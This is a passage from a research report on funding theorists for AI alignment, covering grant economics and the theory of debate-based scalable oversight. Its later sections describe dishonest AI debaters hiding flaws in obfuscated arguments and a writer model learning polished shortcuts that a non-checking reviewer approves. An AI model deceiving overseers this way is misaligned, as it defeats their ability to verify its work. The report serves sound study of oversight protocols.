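A funder can get these benefits without creating an institute. The Alignment Project makes separate grants and gives its researchers access to computers, and a foundation could hire two engineers to work for all its grantees. Daily contact between researchers is harder to fund separately. A review of earlier work in *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants* puts the minimum size of a productive research group at around five to eight people and finds no conclusive evidence that larger groups do better. The group that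 Aaronson's grant could support, with two postdocs and three students, would be just big enough, but a professor with one postdoc and one student would need other theorists nearby.

### The Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing

Theorists have their own large initiative, the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing at the University of California, Berkeley. The Simons Foundation gave $60 million to set it up in 2012 (Yang, 2012, *$60 million Simons Foundation grant to launch theory of computing institute*) and another $35.5 million for a second decade, from 2022 to June 2032 (Computational Complexity, 2020, *Simons Institute Gets Another Decade*). In 2023 a related organisation, Simons Foundation International, gave $40 million more and promised to match up to $25 million from other donors (The Daily Californian, 2023).

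The institute brings theorists from around the world together for a limited time to work on a common subject. It runs two research programmes each semester and several more over the summer. Having researchers from many universities in one place avoids some of the coordination problems that Cummings and Kiesler found. The institute was also interdisciplinary from the start, and its founders hoped to apply the theory of computing to subjects including health care, climate modelling, genetics and economics.

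The founding grant came to about $6 million a year in its first decade. Split across four semester programmes a year, that is at most $1.5 million each, and less after paying for the summer programmes. The same $1.5 million would fund seven one-year grants of $200,000, each supporting a postdoc and a student. Many visitors presumably still drew salaries from their own universities, so the full cost of a programme was higher than the foundation's share.

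It is unknown whether a semester programme does more for theory than seven postdocs and seven students. The blogger at Computational Complexity, who had been part of a rival bid from Chicago, wrote that Berkeley had run the institute well and that the theory community had won. Praise from a losing bidder is some evidence of the institute's value, as is the foundation's decision to renew. But there seems to be no published study comparing participants with similar people who did not take part.

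Comparing theorists who visited a programme with those who accepted an invitation but had to cancel would be a fairer test than counting visitors' papers, because theorists good enough to be invited would have written good papers anyway. The comparison would look for new co-authors or a change of subject. A change of subject is the outcome a safety funder would care about.

### What carries over to alignment

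None of these studies covers alignment, and hardly any separ​ates theory from experiment. They compare small biology grants with large ones. A funder choosing between a theorist and an interdisciplinary institute is choosing between grants that differ in subject as well as size, and either could explain a difference in results.

The finding that probably applies best to theoretical computer science is that funding and output are only weakly linked. In both Canada and the United States, researchers with similar funding produced very different amounts. Funders are therefore likely to gain more from choosing the right theorists than from choosing the right grant size or keeping costs low.

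The funding levels at which returns fall are less likely to carry over from biology to theoretical computer science. A biologist's $400,000 pays for equipment and materials as well as people, while a theorist would spend almost all of it on people. If returns fall because one professor can supervise only so many students, the decline may start at a lower sum in theoretical computer science.

Citation counts are a poor measure of how much research improves safety. A proof that a training method cannot work might get few citations and still stop a company from relying on it. The choice of measure can matter in medicine too. *Comparing the outputs of intramural and extramural grants* (Zheng et al., 2026) found that NIH's grants to universities produced more papers and citations per dollar, but research by NIH's own staff translated more effectively into clinical impact. In AI safety, the equivalent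 of clinical impact is a change in how developers build or test their systems, and nobody has yet linked such changes to grant size.

A safety funder may not want disruption. Good Science Project gives the example of penicillin. Alexander Fleming discovered it, but Howard Florey and others had to work on it for years before doctors could use it. A theorem about oversight may need similar development, and a large team may be better at that.

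If Lin and colleagues are right that small teams' best work often needs ten years to win recognition, a funder who expects dangerous AI systems within five may get little from it. But a developer could use a theorem in the month it appeared, before other academics recognised its importance. Longer funding may also help. NIGMS has a scheme that supports an investigator's research as a whole instead of a particular project, to provide more stability and flexibility. A theorist with that freedom could spend years on a hard problem in alignment, but an evaluator who counted papers after four years might judge the award a failure.

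For a rough estimate, a funder could assume that a researcher-year is equally productive in an institute and on a small grant, then see what happens if either is 50 per cent more productive, which is about the size of the larger differences in the Canadian and BRAIN data. At the prices used earlier, $20 million buys 200 researcher-years through small grants or 150 through an institute. The institute produces more if its researchers are 50 per cent more productive (the equivalent of 225 researcher-years against 200), but only half as much if the researchers on small grants are (150 against 300).

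The share of the work that concerns safety can matter more than either. If a third of the institute's research is about safety, it devotes 50 of its 150 researcher-years to safety, equivalent to 75 after adjusting for its higher productivity. Small grants would produce more safety research than that even if more than half of the work they funded were unrelated to safety. A funder who wants an institute's engineers and daily contact would do better to pay for one that works only on safety.

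## How many theorists would move to safety problems

A grant can pay a theorist for a year without adding a year of safety research. The theorist might have done the same work without the money, or might continue their old research and call it safety in the proposal. The grant might also replace money that another funder would have given, and that funder could then spend it on something else.

A funder can combine these losses by multiplying the shares that remain after each one. If 30 per cent of the work would have happened anyway, 40 per cent of the rest is old research under a new name, and a fifth of the grant replaces someone else's money, the additional share is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about a third. At that rate, a new American postdoc at $121,000 a year would cost $360,000 for each additional year of safety research. An experimenter at $196,000 a year would be better value if more than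 54 per cent of their work were additional.

The simplest way to check whether a grant would move theorists to safety problems is to ask the applicants. UK AISI's *Grants* describes a Challenge Fund, with awards of £50,000 to £200,000, that seeks research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding", but every applicant has a reason to say that about their own project. Looking at what they published in the past three years and asking which current project they would drop would be more informative.

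Relabelling may be easier to spot in theory than in most fields, because a reviewer can skip the introduction and look at the theorem. If the theorem would have made as much sense before anyone worried about AI, the grant has probably changed only how the work is described. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) passes this test. It builds on the old problem of the weak checker and the strong adviser, but studies proof systems that use something specific to AI. A supervisor can return a model to an earlier point in an exchange and ask it something different, which is impossible with a person.

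The risk of replacing another funder's money is greatest where several funders already support a few people. The learning-theoretic agenda, a programme associated with the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, aims to develop a mathematical theory of intelligent agents that covers both humans and AI. Arb Research's annual survey, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, puts the agenda's staff at three and lists four funders. Money from a fifth funder might mostly replace money from the other four. It would still have some value for safety if they spent the savings on other safety research. If a grant replaced NSF money, though, the savings could go to any kind of computing research.

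### The size of the pool

Nobody seems to have published a headcount of theoretical computer scientists, but conference papers give a rough idea. Suppose the two main general conferences, STOC and FOCS, together publish 350 papers a year, with an average of 3.5 authors each. If the typical author appears on 1.3 of these, about 940 different people publish there in a year. Many theorists miss a year or publish mainly at specialist conferences on cryptography or learning theory. The whole field might therefore have around 3,000 active researchers, including students, though that figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

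Far fewer people work on alignment theory. Arb Research estimated the staff of eight programmes in its theory section, in full-time equivalents:

| Programme | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|
| Asymptotic guarantees | 5–10 |
| Heuristic arguments | 1–10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 3 |
| Five others, including work on how AI systems form concepts and when they would accept shutdown | 1–10 each |
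| Total | 14–73 |

The first three programmes are the closest to theoretical computer science, and they have 9 to 23 people in total. By comparison, the survey's estimate for reverse engineering neural networks, one branch of interpretability, is 100 to 200 people. The survey has no estimate for debate or for agent foundations, the study of idealised agents, which Manheim defended. Its compilers say they are not specialists in most of these areas, used only public information, and spent about two hours on each entry.

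Even so, the two populations differ so much in size that errors this large hardly matter. If one theorist in a hundred moved to safety, that would add 30 people, more than the top estimate for the three closest programmes. The pool is therefore big enough for any budget now under discussion. The important questions are whether that many theorists would move and whether they would be good at choosing safety problems.

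Full-time equivalents also don't show how people move. Daniel Murfet left a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus, a non-profit that applies a branch of learning theory to alignment, and is now a founder of Resolution. Aaronson, who spent most of his career on quantum computing, describes himself as "moonlighting" in alignment. His students may still do a lot of safety research, but a funder who counted him as one theorist moved would overcount.

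### Signs of interest

The Alignment Project is the largest test so far of how many researchers will apply for this kind of funding. According to UK AISI, it received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in thirteen applications. The UK government says the winners are in eight countries.

These figures cover every discipline, and UK AISI's announcement does not say how many of the 60 are theory projects. Six of the awards give some idea of the mix:

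- Bergemann and Morris are modelling rules and incentives for AI systems.
- Ben Van Roy of Stanford is building a mathematical model of how training can produce a catastrophically misaligned system, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*.
- John Duchi, also of Stanford, leads a project with Van Roy and Ramesh Johari on what data AI agents need in order to reflect people's honest preferences.
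- Silverstein and Ganguli are testing their new training method.
- LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.
- A team at the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen, Germany, is studying whether models can tell when someone is testing them.

The first two projects are mainly mathematical and the third may be, so two or three of the six are theory. No complexity theorist or cryptographer leads any of the three. The six awards are a poor sample because UK AISI or a university chose to publicise them, and the true number of theory projects could be anywhere from ten to thirty.

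Ten to thirty projects would still be a lot for such a small field. The Tübingen grant pays for five researchers to work full time for two years. If the average theory grant paid for only two, the programme would support 20 to 60 people, compared with the 9 to 23 whom Arb Research counted in the closest programmes. Some of the people it supported would have worked on similar questions anyway. Van Roy and Duchi are established professors, and a statistician might well study what data a system needs to learn preferences, whether or not that counts as safety research.

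An application is also weak evidence that a theorist is willing to change fields, because it takes only a few days to write and academics apply to most funds that might pay them. Papers are stronger evidence because they take longer, and at least four theory papers on supervising stronger AI systems appeared between July and November 2026. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) adapts earlier work on delegating computation to a stronger but untrusted computer. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that the study of scalable oversight should centre on learning. The paper on rewinding is another of the four.

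The fourth, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), shows how hard it is to credit a paper to a grant. Aaronson's grant supports one author, and IFML, the $20 million institute on the same campus, supports another. Both funders could list the paper among their results. If either funder had pulled out, the author supported by the other might have written something similar alone, or nothing at all.

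Theorists have also begun to promote the subject among themselves. In June 2026 STOC hosted a three-day workshop whose organisers wanted to persuade theorists that trustworthy AI offers them good research problems. The workshop's page, *The Role of Theory in Trustworthy & Interpretable AI* (STOC, 2026), says that recent progress in generative AI "has largely proceeded without engaging with" the foundations of theoretical computer science. The organisers' list of questions includes safety and interpretability, but also how to trace a model's behaviour to its training data and how to tell whether a person or an AI produced something, so a theorist could take up the invitation without working on anything a safety funder cares about.

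This interest suggests a good supply of theorists for safety work, but it also makes it less clear that new funding would change what they work on. The more theorists take up safety on university salaries or NSF money, the more likely the next applicant would have done so without a new grant. Funding makes the most difference for theorists who are interested in safety but haven't started working on it, and they are the hardest to identify from publications.

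Short visits are one way to find theorists who would move to safety problems. PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other fields into AI safety, and Iliad, which specialises in mathematical approaches, planned a six-week residency in London for January and February 2026. According to PIBBSS's *Research Residency 2026*, it was for people with doctorates or comparable experience in mathematics, theoretical physics, theoretical computer science and similar subjects. Each would work with a mentor and finish with a research proposal, which Iliad would help them send to funders who might pay for another 6 to 24 months. Christiano's Alignment Research Center runs its ten-week visits partly as a trial, and hopes to offer permanent jobs to visitors who do well.

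The stipend for the London residency was $6,000 to $15,000, so a year of one postdoc costs as much as eight to twenty stipends. Suppose mentors, rent and staff bring the full cost to $30,000 a person, and one in five residents goes on to work in alignment but wouldn't have without the residency. Each recruit would then cost $150,000 before salary. If the rate were one in two, each would cost $60,000. Nobody can say which rate is closer without following up with the residents, and a funder should ask for that before paying for another cohort.

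### Public money is getting scarcer

Theorists may be more willing to move because NSF, their usual funder, is making fewer grants. Granted's *NSF's Biggest AI Funding Door Closes September 10* (2026) reports that NSF's computing directorate had made 474 new grants in the fiscal year by 19 August 2026, 43 per cent fewer than the 2021 to 2024 average of 838 at the same point. Granted sells grant-writing software and has an interest in making applicants anxious, so a funder should check the figures with NSF before relying on them.

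Granted also reports that NSF as a whole had made 5,684 new grants by that date, the fewest in four decades. In July, NSF took back about $300 million from two directorates, and staff had to withdraw more than 150 proposals they had already recommended for funding. About a billion dollars of NSF's budget was in a central account that the ordinary programmes could not use. Granted expects the success rate in the main computing programme to drop from around 22 per cent to the low teens.

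None of these figures is specific to theory. The theory of algorithms is one of eleven areas in that programme, and if it lost an even share of the 364 missing grants, it lost about 33. If each grant would have supported a postdoc and a student, that is 66 junior theorists, about as many as Arb Research's highest estimate for all eight alignment programmes. NSF's typical theory grant may be especially likely to be cut. The agency's average new award grew by 15 per cent in 2025 while the number of awards fell by 20 per cent, and Granted argues that modest projects with a single leader lose funding first.

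When theorists lose NSF grants, a safety funder could hire good people who would otherwise leave research. If a postdoc is about to take a job in finance, a grant adds a whole researcher-year. But a professor who has just lost an NSF grant has a strong incentive to describe the same project as AI safety, so relabelling should increase too. Students and postdocs who have not yet chosen a research programme are probably the least risky to fund, since they have less old work to relabel.

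In February 2026, the UK government said that the Alignment Project would open a second funding round in the summer, as UK AISI had earlier told applicants to expect. UK AISI now thinks a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. Part of the reason may be that some of the team that ran the fund have left with Irving to start Resolution.

With the Alignment Project closed, the funding gap is large by the standards of the field. Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, gave about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The Alignment Project's £27 million, about $36 million, is three times that. The Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is even larger, at £59 million, but it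 pursues one approach to safety. A grant from another funder is therefore less likely to replace money that theorists would have received anyway.

The obvious place to start is with the 41 proposals that UK AISI shortlisted but did not fund, since the applicants had already worked with its staff on plans and budgets. At the project's average of £450,000 each, all 41 would cost about £18 million. If between a sixth and a half are theory, as the guess of ten to thirty winners implies, funding those seven to twenty proposals would cost £3 million to £9 million. Expert reviewers turned them down, and some of the applicants will have found other money or lost interest, but a funder would still learn more about the supply of willing theorists from the list than from another open call. UK AISI would presumably need the applicants' permission to share it.

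### Finding problems

Funding theorists does not help if they have nothing useful to prove. Aaronson says finding good problems has been the main difficulty in his own alignment research. After several years, he has no systematic answer to what theorists should do, only a collection of cases where their methods helped or might help. He has asked alignment researchers to send his group problems, and would like the group to become "a sort of theory consulting shop".

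Most worries about AI are not defined precisely enough to prove theorems about. Once someone supplies the definitions, progress can be quick and does not always require a well-known researcher. Christiano posed a precise conjecture about when it is possible to explain a neural network's behaviour. Aaronson and John Dunbar, an undergraduate, then worked out for which networks the question makes sense, though they did not settle the conjecture. Dunbar could contribute to alignment theory because Christiano had already defined the problem precisely, which is the part Aaronson finds hardest.

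UK AISI tried to supply such questions in bulk. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a page of its research agenda, sets out problems in scalable oversight for complexity theorists, including how to improve debate. There is some sign that theorists read this sort of guidance. The paper on rewinding quotes a technical condition that members of UK AISI's team say a result on interactive proofs must meet to be relevant to AI safety. Resolution reports that research on heuristic arguments has also been producing conjectures that complexity theorists elsewhere may be able to settle.

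If problems are the bottleneck, another postdoc in a group with no safety problems to work on is worth less than the average postdoc. Additional funding should go to someone who can turn a safety worry into a mathematical question, such as an experienced alignment researcher who advises theory groups. At $312,500 a year including benefits, an adviser who gave each of ten projects one day every two weeks would cost about $31,000 per project, adding 16 per cent to the cost of a $200,000 grant. If a third of the group's work would otherwise have been additional and on safety, the adviser would have to raise that share to 39 per cent to be worth the money, which seems a modest increase. The Alignment Project offered its grantees something similar, an expert on UK AISI's alignment team to discuss ideas with.

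Prizes for solved problems would be cheaper still, but they suit a later stage. Prizes attract people to questions already written down, and Aaronson's difficulty is that too few people write such questions down.

### Finding mentors

Advisers are scarce as well. Resolution says a shortage of experienced researchers who could join founding teams is now one of the things stopping funders from spending their money. It hopes to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and to raise $100 million to $150 million at first, much of it for automated research. It will hire at various levels of seniority but does not plan to hire people who need substantial mentoring. It admits this could make things worse for early-career researchers, because it will compete for the people who might have trained them.

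If half of the 9 to 23 people in the closest programmes could each guide three newcomers, alignment theory could absorb roughly 14 to 35 at a time. The Alignment Project may already have used up much of that capacity. But hundreds of ordinary theory professors can teach the mathematics, and they would need alignment researchers mainly for help in choosing problems. The limit therefore applies more to advice than to supervision, and sharing one adviser among ten groups would let the field absorb many more newcomers.

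Resolution's own growth is less certain to add theorists to alignment. Its founders come from UK AISI and Timaeus, so they were already working on it. They may do better work together, which is their main argument for a large organisation, but paying them to change employers does not add theorists. The number would grow only if Resolution later recruited from outside the field. It is well placed to do so, since it can offer established theorists a large group of colleagues. At first, though, funding Resolution would mostly improve conditions for existing researchers.

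That leaves a gap at the junior end, which Resolution would like someone else to fill. It suggests jobs like postdocs for younger researchers with their own ideas. Aaronson's two-year fellowships are one model, and at $121,000 a year, a funder could pay for eight more for about $1.9 million. Each fellow would need a host who knows the mathematics and regular access to an adviser who knows which problems matter. A funder who could find only four suitable pairs of host and adviser should fund only four fellowships.

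## Complexity theory and game theory for supervising stronger systems

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety closest to what complexity theorists already study. In an interactive proof, such as the test with the two balls, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover it does not trust. The rules must ensure completeness, meaning that an honest prover can persuade the verifier of a true claim, and soundness, meaning that a dishonest prover has almost no chance of persuading the verifier of a false one.

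IP = PSPACE guarantees both, but only for problems written out as an exact procedure. Nobody has such a procedure for judging whether a legal contract is sound. Theorists therefore treat human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without showing how. A theorem relativises if it still holds when the computation can consult any oracle. IP = PSPACE does not relativise, as *How to Avoid Debate* explains, but a similar theorem with two competing provers does. Leaving the verdict to a human judge also weakens Aaronson's objection that nobody can define good behaviour mathematically.

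### What a second adviser adds

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems to debate each other in a zero-sum game. Two systems each give an answer, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which one said the most useful true things.

In one example from "AI safety via debate", Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate can be short because it follows only the line of argument the two sides most disagree about, instead of giving the judge a full list of points for and against each place.

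To work out how much debate adds, they replaced the person with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time (the "modest" time in the earlier example). Which problems the algorithm can solve depends on the arguments it receives.

| What the judge hears | Problems it can settle |
|---|---|
| Nothing | P: those it can solve alone |
| One adviser's evidence, with no questions | NP: those with evidence that is quick to check |
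| One statement and one reply | The second level of a ladder of classes above P |
| A debate that can grow longer with the problem | PSPACE: those a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory |

A single adviser can give a judge a completed sudoku, which is hard to find but easy to check. To prove that White can force a win in a long board game, a lone adviser would have to list White's answer to every possible reply by Black, and the list could be astronomically long. Two debaters can play the game instead, and the judge only has to know the rules. The PSPACE result assumes optimal play, so both debaters need unlimited computing power.

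### A claim with a million parts

Suppose a company has 1,048,576 (2^20) transactions, and Alice claims that exactly 300 are fraudulent when the true number is 301. The transactions are the leaves of a tree that divides in two at each of 20 levels.

1. Alice splits the transactions into halves and claims 140 frauds in the first and 160 in the second. The judge checks that these add up to 300.
2. The true numbers are 141 and 160, so Bob disputes the first half.
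3. Alice splits that half in two and gives a number for each part. Her total for the half was wrong, so at least one of the new numbers must be wrong too, and Bob disputes it.
4. After 20 splits a single transaction is left. Alice and Bob disagree about whether it is fraudulent, and the judge examines it.

The judge has done 20 additions and examined one transaction instead of a million. If Alice had told the truth, every number she gave would have been right, and the last transaction would have matched her number whichever part of the total Bob challenged. Irving and colleagues used the same method to count the prime numbers below some very large number.

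In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how little a judge has to read in general. In one of their protocols, Alice writes down the result of each step of a calculation, Bob points to a wrong one, and the judge checks only that step. For a calculation of *s* steps, the judge reads log₂(*s*) + 3 bits, or about 33 for a billion steps. They also proved that no protocol can do much better. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge must read at least 20 bits, and choosing at random which bits to read saves at most three. These results again assume all-powerful debaters, so Bob can always find the wrong step.

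### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Real AI systems have limited computing power, so Bob may know that Alice's total is wrong but have to guess each time which half contains the error. He would guess right 20 times in a row only about once in a million debates, so debate would be no more useful to the judge than examining the transactions one by one.

Beth Barnes ran into this problem at OpenAI, where Irving had hired her to test debate with people in place of AI systems. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that her debaters argued about physics questions with counterintuitive answers, many from the book *Thinking Physics*. Irving told 80,000 Hours that she found and fixed several other weaknesses in the rules before getting stuck on this one. A dishonest debater would give a long, complicated argument containing a mistake that neither side could locate. The honest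 debater could only protest that something was wrong, and the dishonest one would reply that an opponent who really knew of a flaw could point to it.

Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but does not reveal its factors. Alice claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and says that no range contains a factor. Both she and her opponent Bob know that at least one of these statements about the ranges is false. To find out which, Bob would have to factor the number, which he can't do in any reasonable time if it is large enough.

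Irving thinks other forms of scalable oversight could fail in the same way, including those where a model critiques its own answers against written principles. Solving the problem for debate might therefore help methods that AI companies already use.

### Two repairs

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents rules under which an honest debater can always win with a polynomial amount of work, even if the liar does exponentially more. But Alice must write out her whole argument in steps a person could judge. In the fraud example, she would give a verdict on all 1,048,576 transactions, and Bob would look for a wrong one. The judge still examines only one, but the debaters no longer have the advantage of following a single path. For a large piece of software, Alice would have to write documentation thorough enough to answer every plausible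 criticism in advance.

The 2025 paper is about prover-estimator debate, which goes back to following one path. Bob only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true, and no longer has to find the error.

1. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for the subclaims.
3. Alice chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
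4. The debate moves on to that subclaim, and a person judges the last one.

Alice scores in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she gets its direction right. Suppose she has ten subclaims, one is false, and she doesn't know which. Bob gives each a 10 per cent chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, so Bob is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides a flaw in the same way in the next round, his error falls to one percentage point. A flaw that Alice cannot find herself therefore adds almost nothing to her score.

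The main theorem gives Alice's expected score in terms of the number of levels, *d*, and a measure of the argument's sensitivity, ρ. An honest Alice who can answer every subclaim scores at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on nearly all questions, whatever Bob does. For any other Alice, there is a Bob who can hold her average score to

(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(*d*+1) + η

where η is a margin that Bob can shrink by doing more computing. An Alice who is right 60 per cent of the time therefore gets little more than 60 per cent of what an honest, knowledgeable one is sure of. A developer could use her score to tell whether training had worked.

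The theorem requires Alice's argument to be stable, meaning that if each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing. Suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion follows the majority. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it, so ρ is 4. In a mathematical proof with 100 steps, one wrong step is enough to overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 100. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a future system could leave mathematical claims to a proof checker such as Lean and use debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

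The protocol limits a dishonest prover even without stability, but an honest prover needs stability to win. If Alice knows only a fragile argument for a true claim, she loses, so the protocol would sometimes reject good work. That is safer than accepting bad work, but it could make the protocol less useful.

Three other costs remain:

- **Computing.** The bound on Bob's computing contains the factor 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each round. The factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.
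- **Finding Bob.** The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but its method of constructing him needs the correct answers. Training would have to find him some other way.
- **Rare mistakes.** The guarantee is an average over many questions, so Alice could still be wrong on an important one.

The first version of the theorem, from June 2025, also contained an error. Its definition of stability used conditional probabilities (the chance that one subclaim is true given the others) instead of the overall chance that each is true. Lijie Chen of Berkeley and Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun of UT Austin, who coauthored the July 2026 version, found and fixed the mistake. Aaronson's grant supports Li, and IFML supports Xun.

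Catching this error is one of the more concrete results of theory funding so far. Anyone who had designed a training method around the original theorem would have relied on a faulty guarantee. Others might have caught the error eventually, but few people work on debate theory, so a grant that adds two careful readers could make a real difference.

### Debate theory in 2026

The three who corrected the theorem then worked with Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind on a simpler protocol. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Alice lists her subclaims and says which are true. Bob can object that her conclusion depends too heavily on a few of them, and if he is right she loses. Otherwise he picks one at random, using odds he can calculate from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues with that one.

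Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the papers in a field support some assumption, when in fact at most half do. She has then misdescribed at least a sixth of the papers. If Bob picks one at random from those she counted as favourable, he has at least a one-in-four chance of choosing a paper she lied about. If she had claimed 50 papers out of 99, a single mistake would overturn the majority, and Bob could win by objecting.

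With five levels like this, one debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 (4^5) chance of catching a lie, and about 4,700 debates would give a 99 per cent chance. Checking everything at the bottom of a tree with 99 branches at each level would take 9.5 billion judgements. But each debate ends with a human judgement, and 4,700 of them is still a lot for a single question. Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 that a model could learn to predict the judge's verdicts and handle most debates, which would save money but add another system that might be wrong.

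The new protocol works for every question, not just on average, and Bob no longer needs a strategy tailored to Alice's. The paper also proves that any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box needs on the order of ρ^*d* judgements for an argument of that sensitivity, so none can do much better than this one. Theorists who want to use far fewer judgements now know they must drop the black-box assumption or find a way to use Bob's own knowledge of the subject.

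In *How to Avoid Debate*, which the Alignment Project helped to fund, Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi of MIT do without Bob. They doubt that developers can count on having two equally able models, one of them truthful. In one of their protocols, a single AI system uses cryptography to commit itself to all the human judgements its answer relies on, so that it cannot change them later. The verifier then checks some of them at random. Suppose the answer would stay the same if up to 1 per cent of the judgements were wrong. If the answer is wrong, more than 1 per cent of the judgements must be wrong, and 200 checks would miss them all less than 14 per cent of the time. About 460 checks would reduce that to 1 per cent.

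An earlier theorem by Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan shows that no protocol with a single prover can do this for every computation, so some restriction is unavoidable. The MIT protocols also assume that people know how to do the task but lack the time, so they do not cover work that nobody would know how to do, which may be where oversight matters most.

Two other papers concern what a debate reveals. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that honest debaters who keep to the task can still disclose information they should not. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) takes a proof that certain protocols cannot hide the prover's evidence from the verifier and extends it to debates with an efficient honest opponent. Debate might therefore be unable to settle a dispute about a company's AI system without showing the judge confidential evidence.

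### Whether training reaches the safe equilibrium

An equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. A theorem may show that honesty is an equilibrium, but training may still lead models to other strategies.

Suppose a developer trains two models together, a writer and a reviewer. The writer can work honestly or take a shortcut, and the reviewer can check the work or approve it unchecked. Each cell in the table gives the writer's score, then the reviewer's.

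| | Reviewer checks | Reviewer waves it through |
|---|---|---|
| Writer is honest | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Writer takes a shortcut | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

The shortcut looks polished and its flaw is well hidden, so it scores 2 whether or not the reviewer checks it, and checking wastes effort. Honest work looks less impressive and scores only if the reviewer confirms it.

It is an equilibrium for the writer to work honestly and the reviewer to check, and this is the best result for both models. It is also an equilibrium for the writer to take shortcuts and the reviewer not to check. Honest work is better for the writer only if the reviewer checks more than two-thirds of the time, and checking is better for the reviewer only if the writer is honest more than two-thirds of the time. If both models start by choosing at random, the writer will learn to take shortcuts and the reviewer will learn not to check.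 If the writer starts out honest 80 per cent of the time and the reviewer starts out checking 80 per cent of the time, both will learn to do so more often.

Irving described similar possibilities to 80,000 Hours. A training method may have both a good state and a bad one that pull in nearby models, or it may have no good state at all. He also gave the example of a Go program that trains only against a weak opponent of fixed strength. It learns tricks that beat that opponent, then loses badly to a strong one. A model that trains against a weak judge could fail in the same way.

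Debate is zero-sum, so no equilibrium can be worse for both players than another. But training could still be unstable. Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that debaters might learn to be honest, forget how to answer lies, and then lose to a debater that started lying again.

The two recent protocols place different demands on training. The guarantee for prover-estimator debate is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice settles on a strategy first and Bob then finds the best reply. If Alice keeps learning, Bob's reply may become outdated. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, honesty is a dominant strategy for both sides, meaning it is best whatever the other does. The paper predicts that this will make training much more stable, which is plausible, but it reports no training runs.

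Mechanism design is the economist's term for designing rules that reward good behaviour. In the small game, the developer could have a person audit one answer in ten and score any shortcut found at −20. A shortcut would then score −0.2 on average, while honest work would never score below zero. The writer would learn to be honest whatever the reviewer did, and the reviewer would then learn to check. But the auditor must be able to recognise a shortcut, so the rule would fail against an obfuscated argument.

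Dirk Bergemann, one of the economists with an Alignment Project grant, and his colleagues published work in 2026 on a harder version of this problem, in which the designer does not know what the AI system wants or what it can do. EC, a leading conference on economics and computation, scheduled a workshop on incentives and alignment for 6 July 2026. The organisers invited papers on mechanism and contract design, incentives for debate, and how markets might fail when AI systems are misaligned. They welcomed unfinished papers and planned no formal proceedings, so the workshop is better evidence of interest than of results.

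### Experiments with debate

The first machine experiment, in the 2018 paper, used pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole picture, while the judge, a small neural network, saw only the four or six pixels they chose to reveal. One program argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The table shows how often the judge picked the right digit.

| Pixels revealed | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar can change its story | Debate, liar must name a digit first |
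|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Debate helped, and it helped more when the dishonest program had to commit to one answer. But neither program could lie about a pixel, and the game involved nothing like a long argument with a hidden flaw.

Later researchers studied written arguments. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, people debated in free text and quoted evidence, and judges could question them. The judges gave probabilities instead of verdicts so they could express doubt when a debate was confusing. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

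*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) sums up this experiment and two from 2024, which between them used people and language models as judges. Judges were less accurate with a consultant than with two debaters. When the consultants were people, they caused many of the judges' mistakes by obscuring the relevant evidence. These results suggest that hearing an opposing debater helps a judge who lacks information. They do not show that training a model through debate would make it honest, or that the advantage would remain if the debaters were far more capable than the judge.

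Irving said in 2026 that models could manage only a couple of turns of adversarial argument before their accuracy collapsed. The fraud example needs 20 turns. Newer models may do better, but experiments with such short debates can't test the theorems about long ones.

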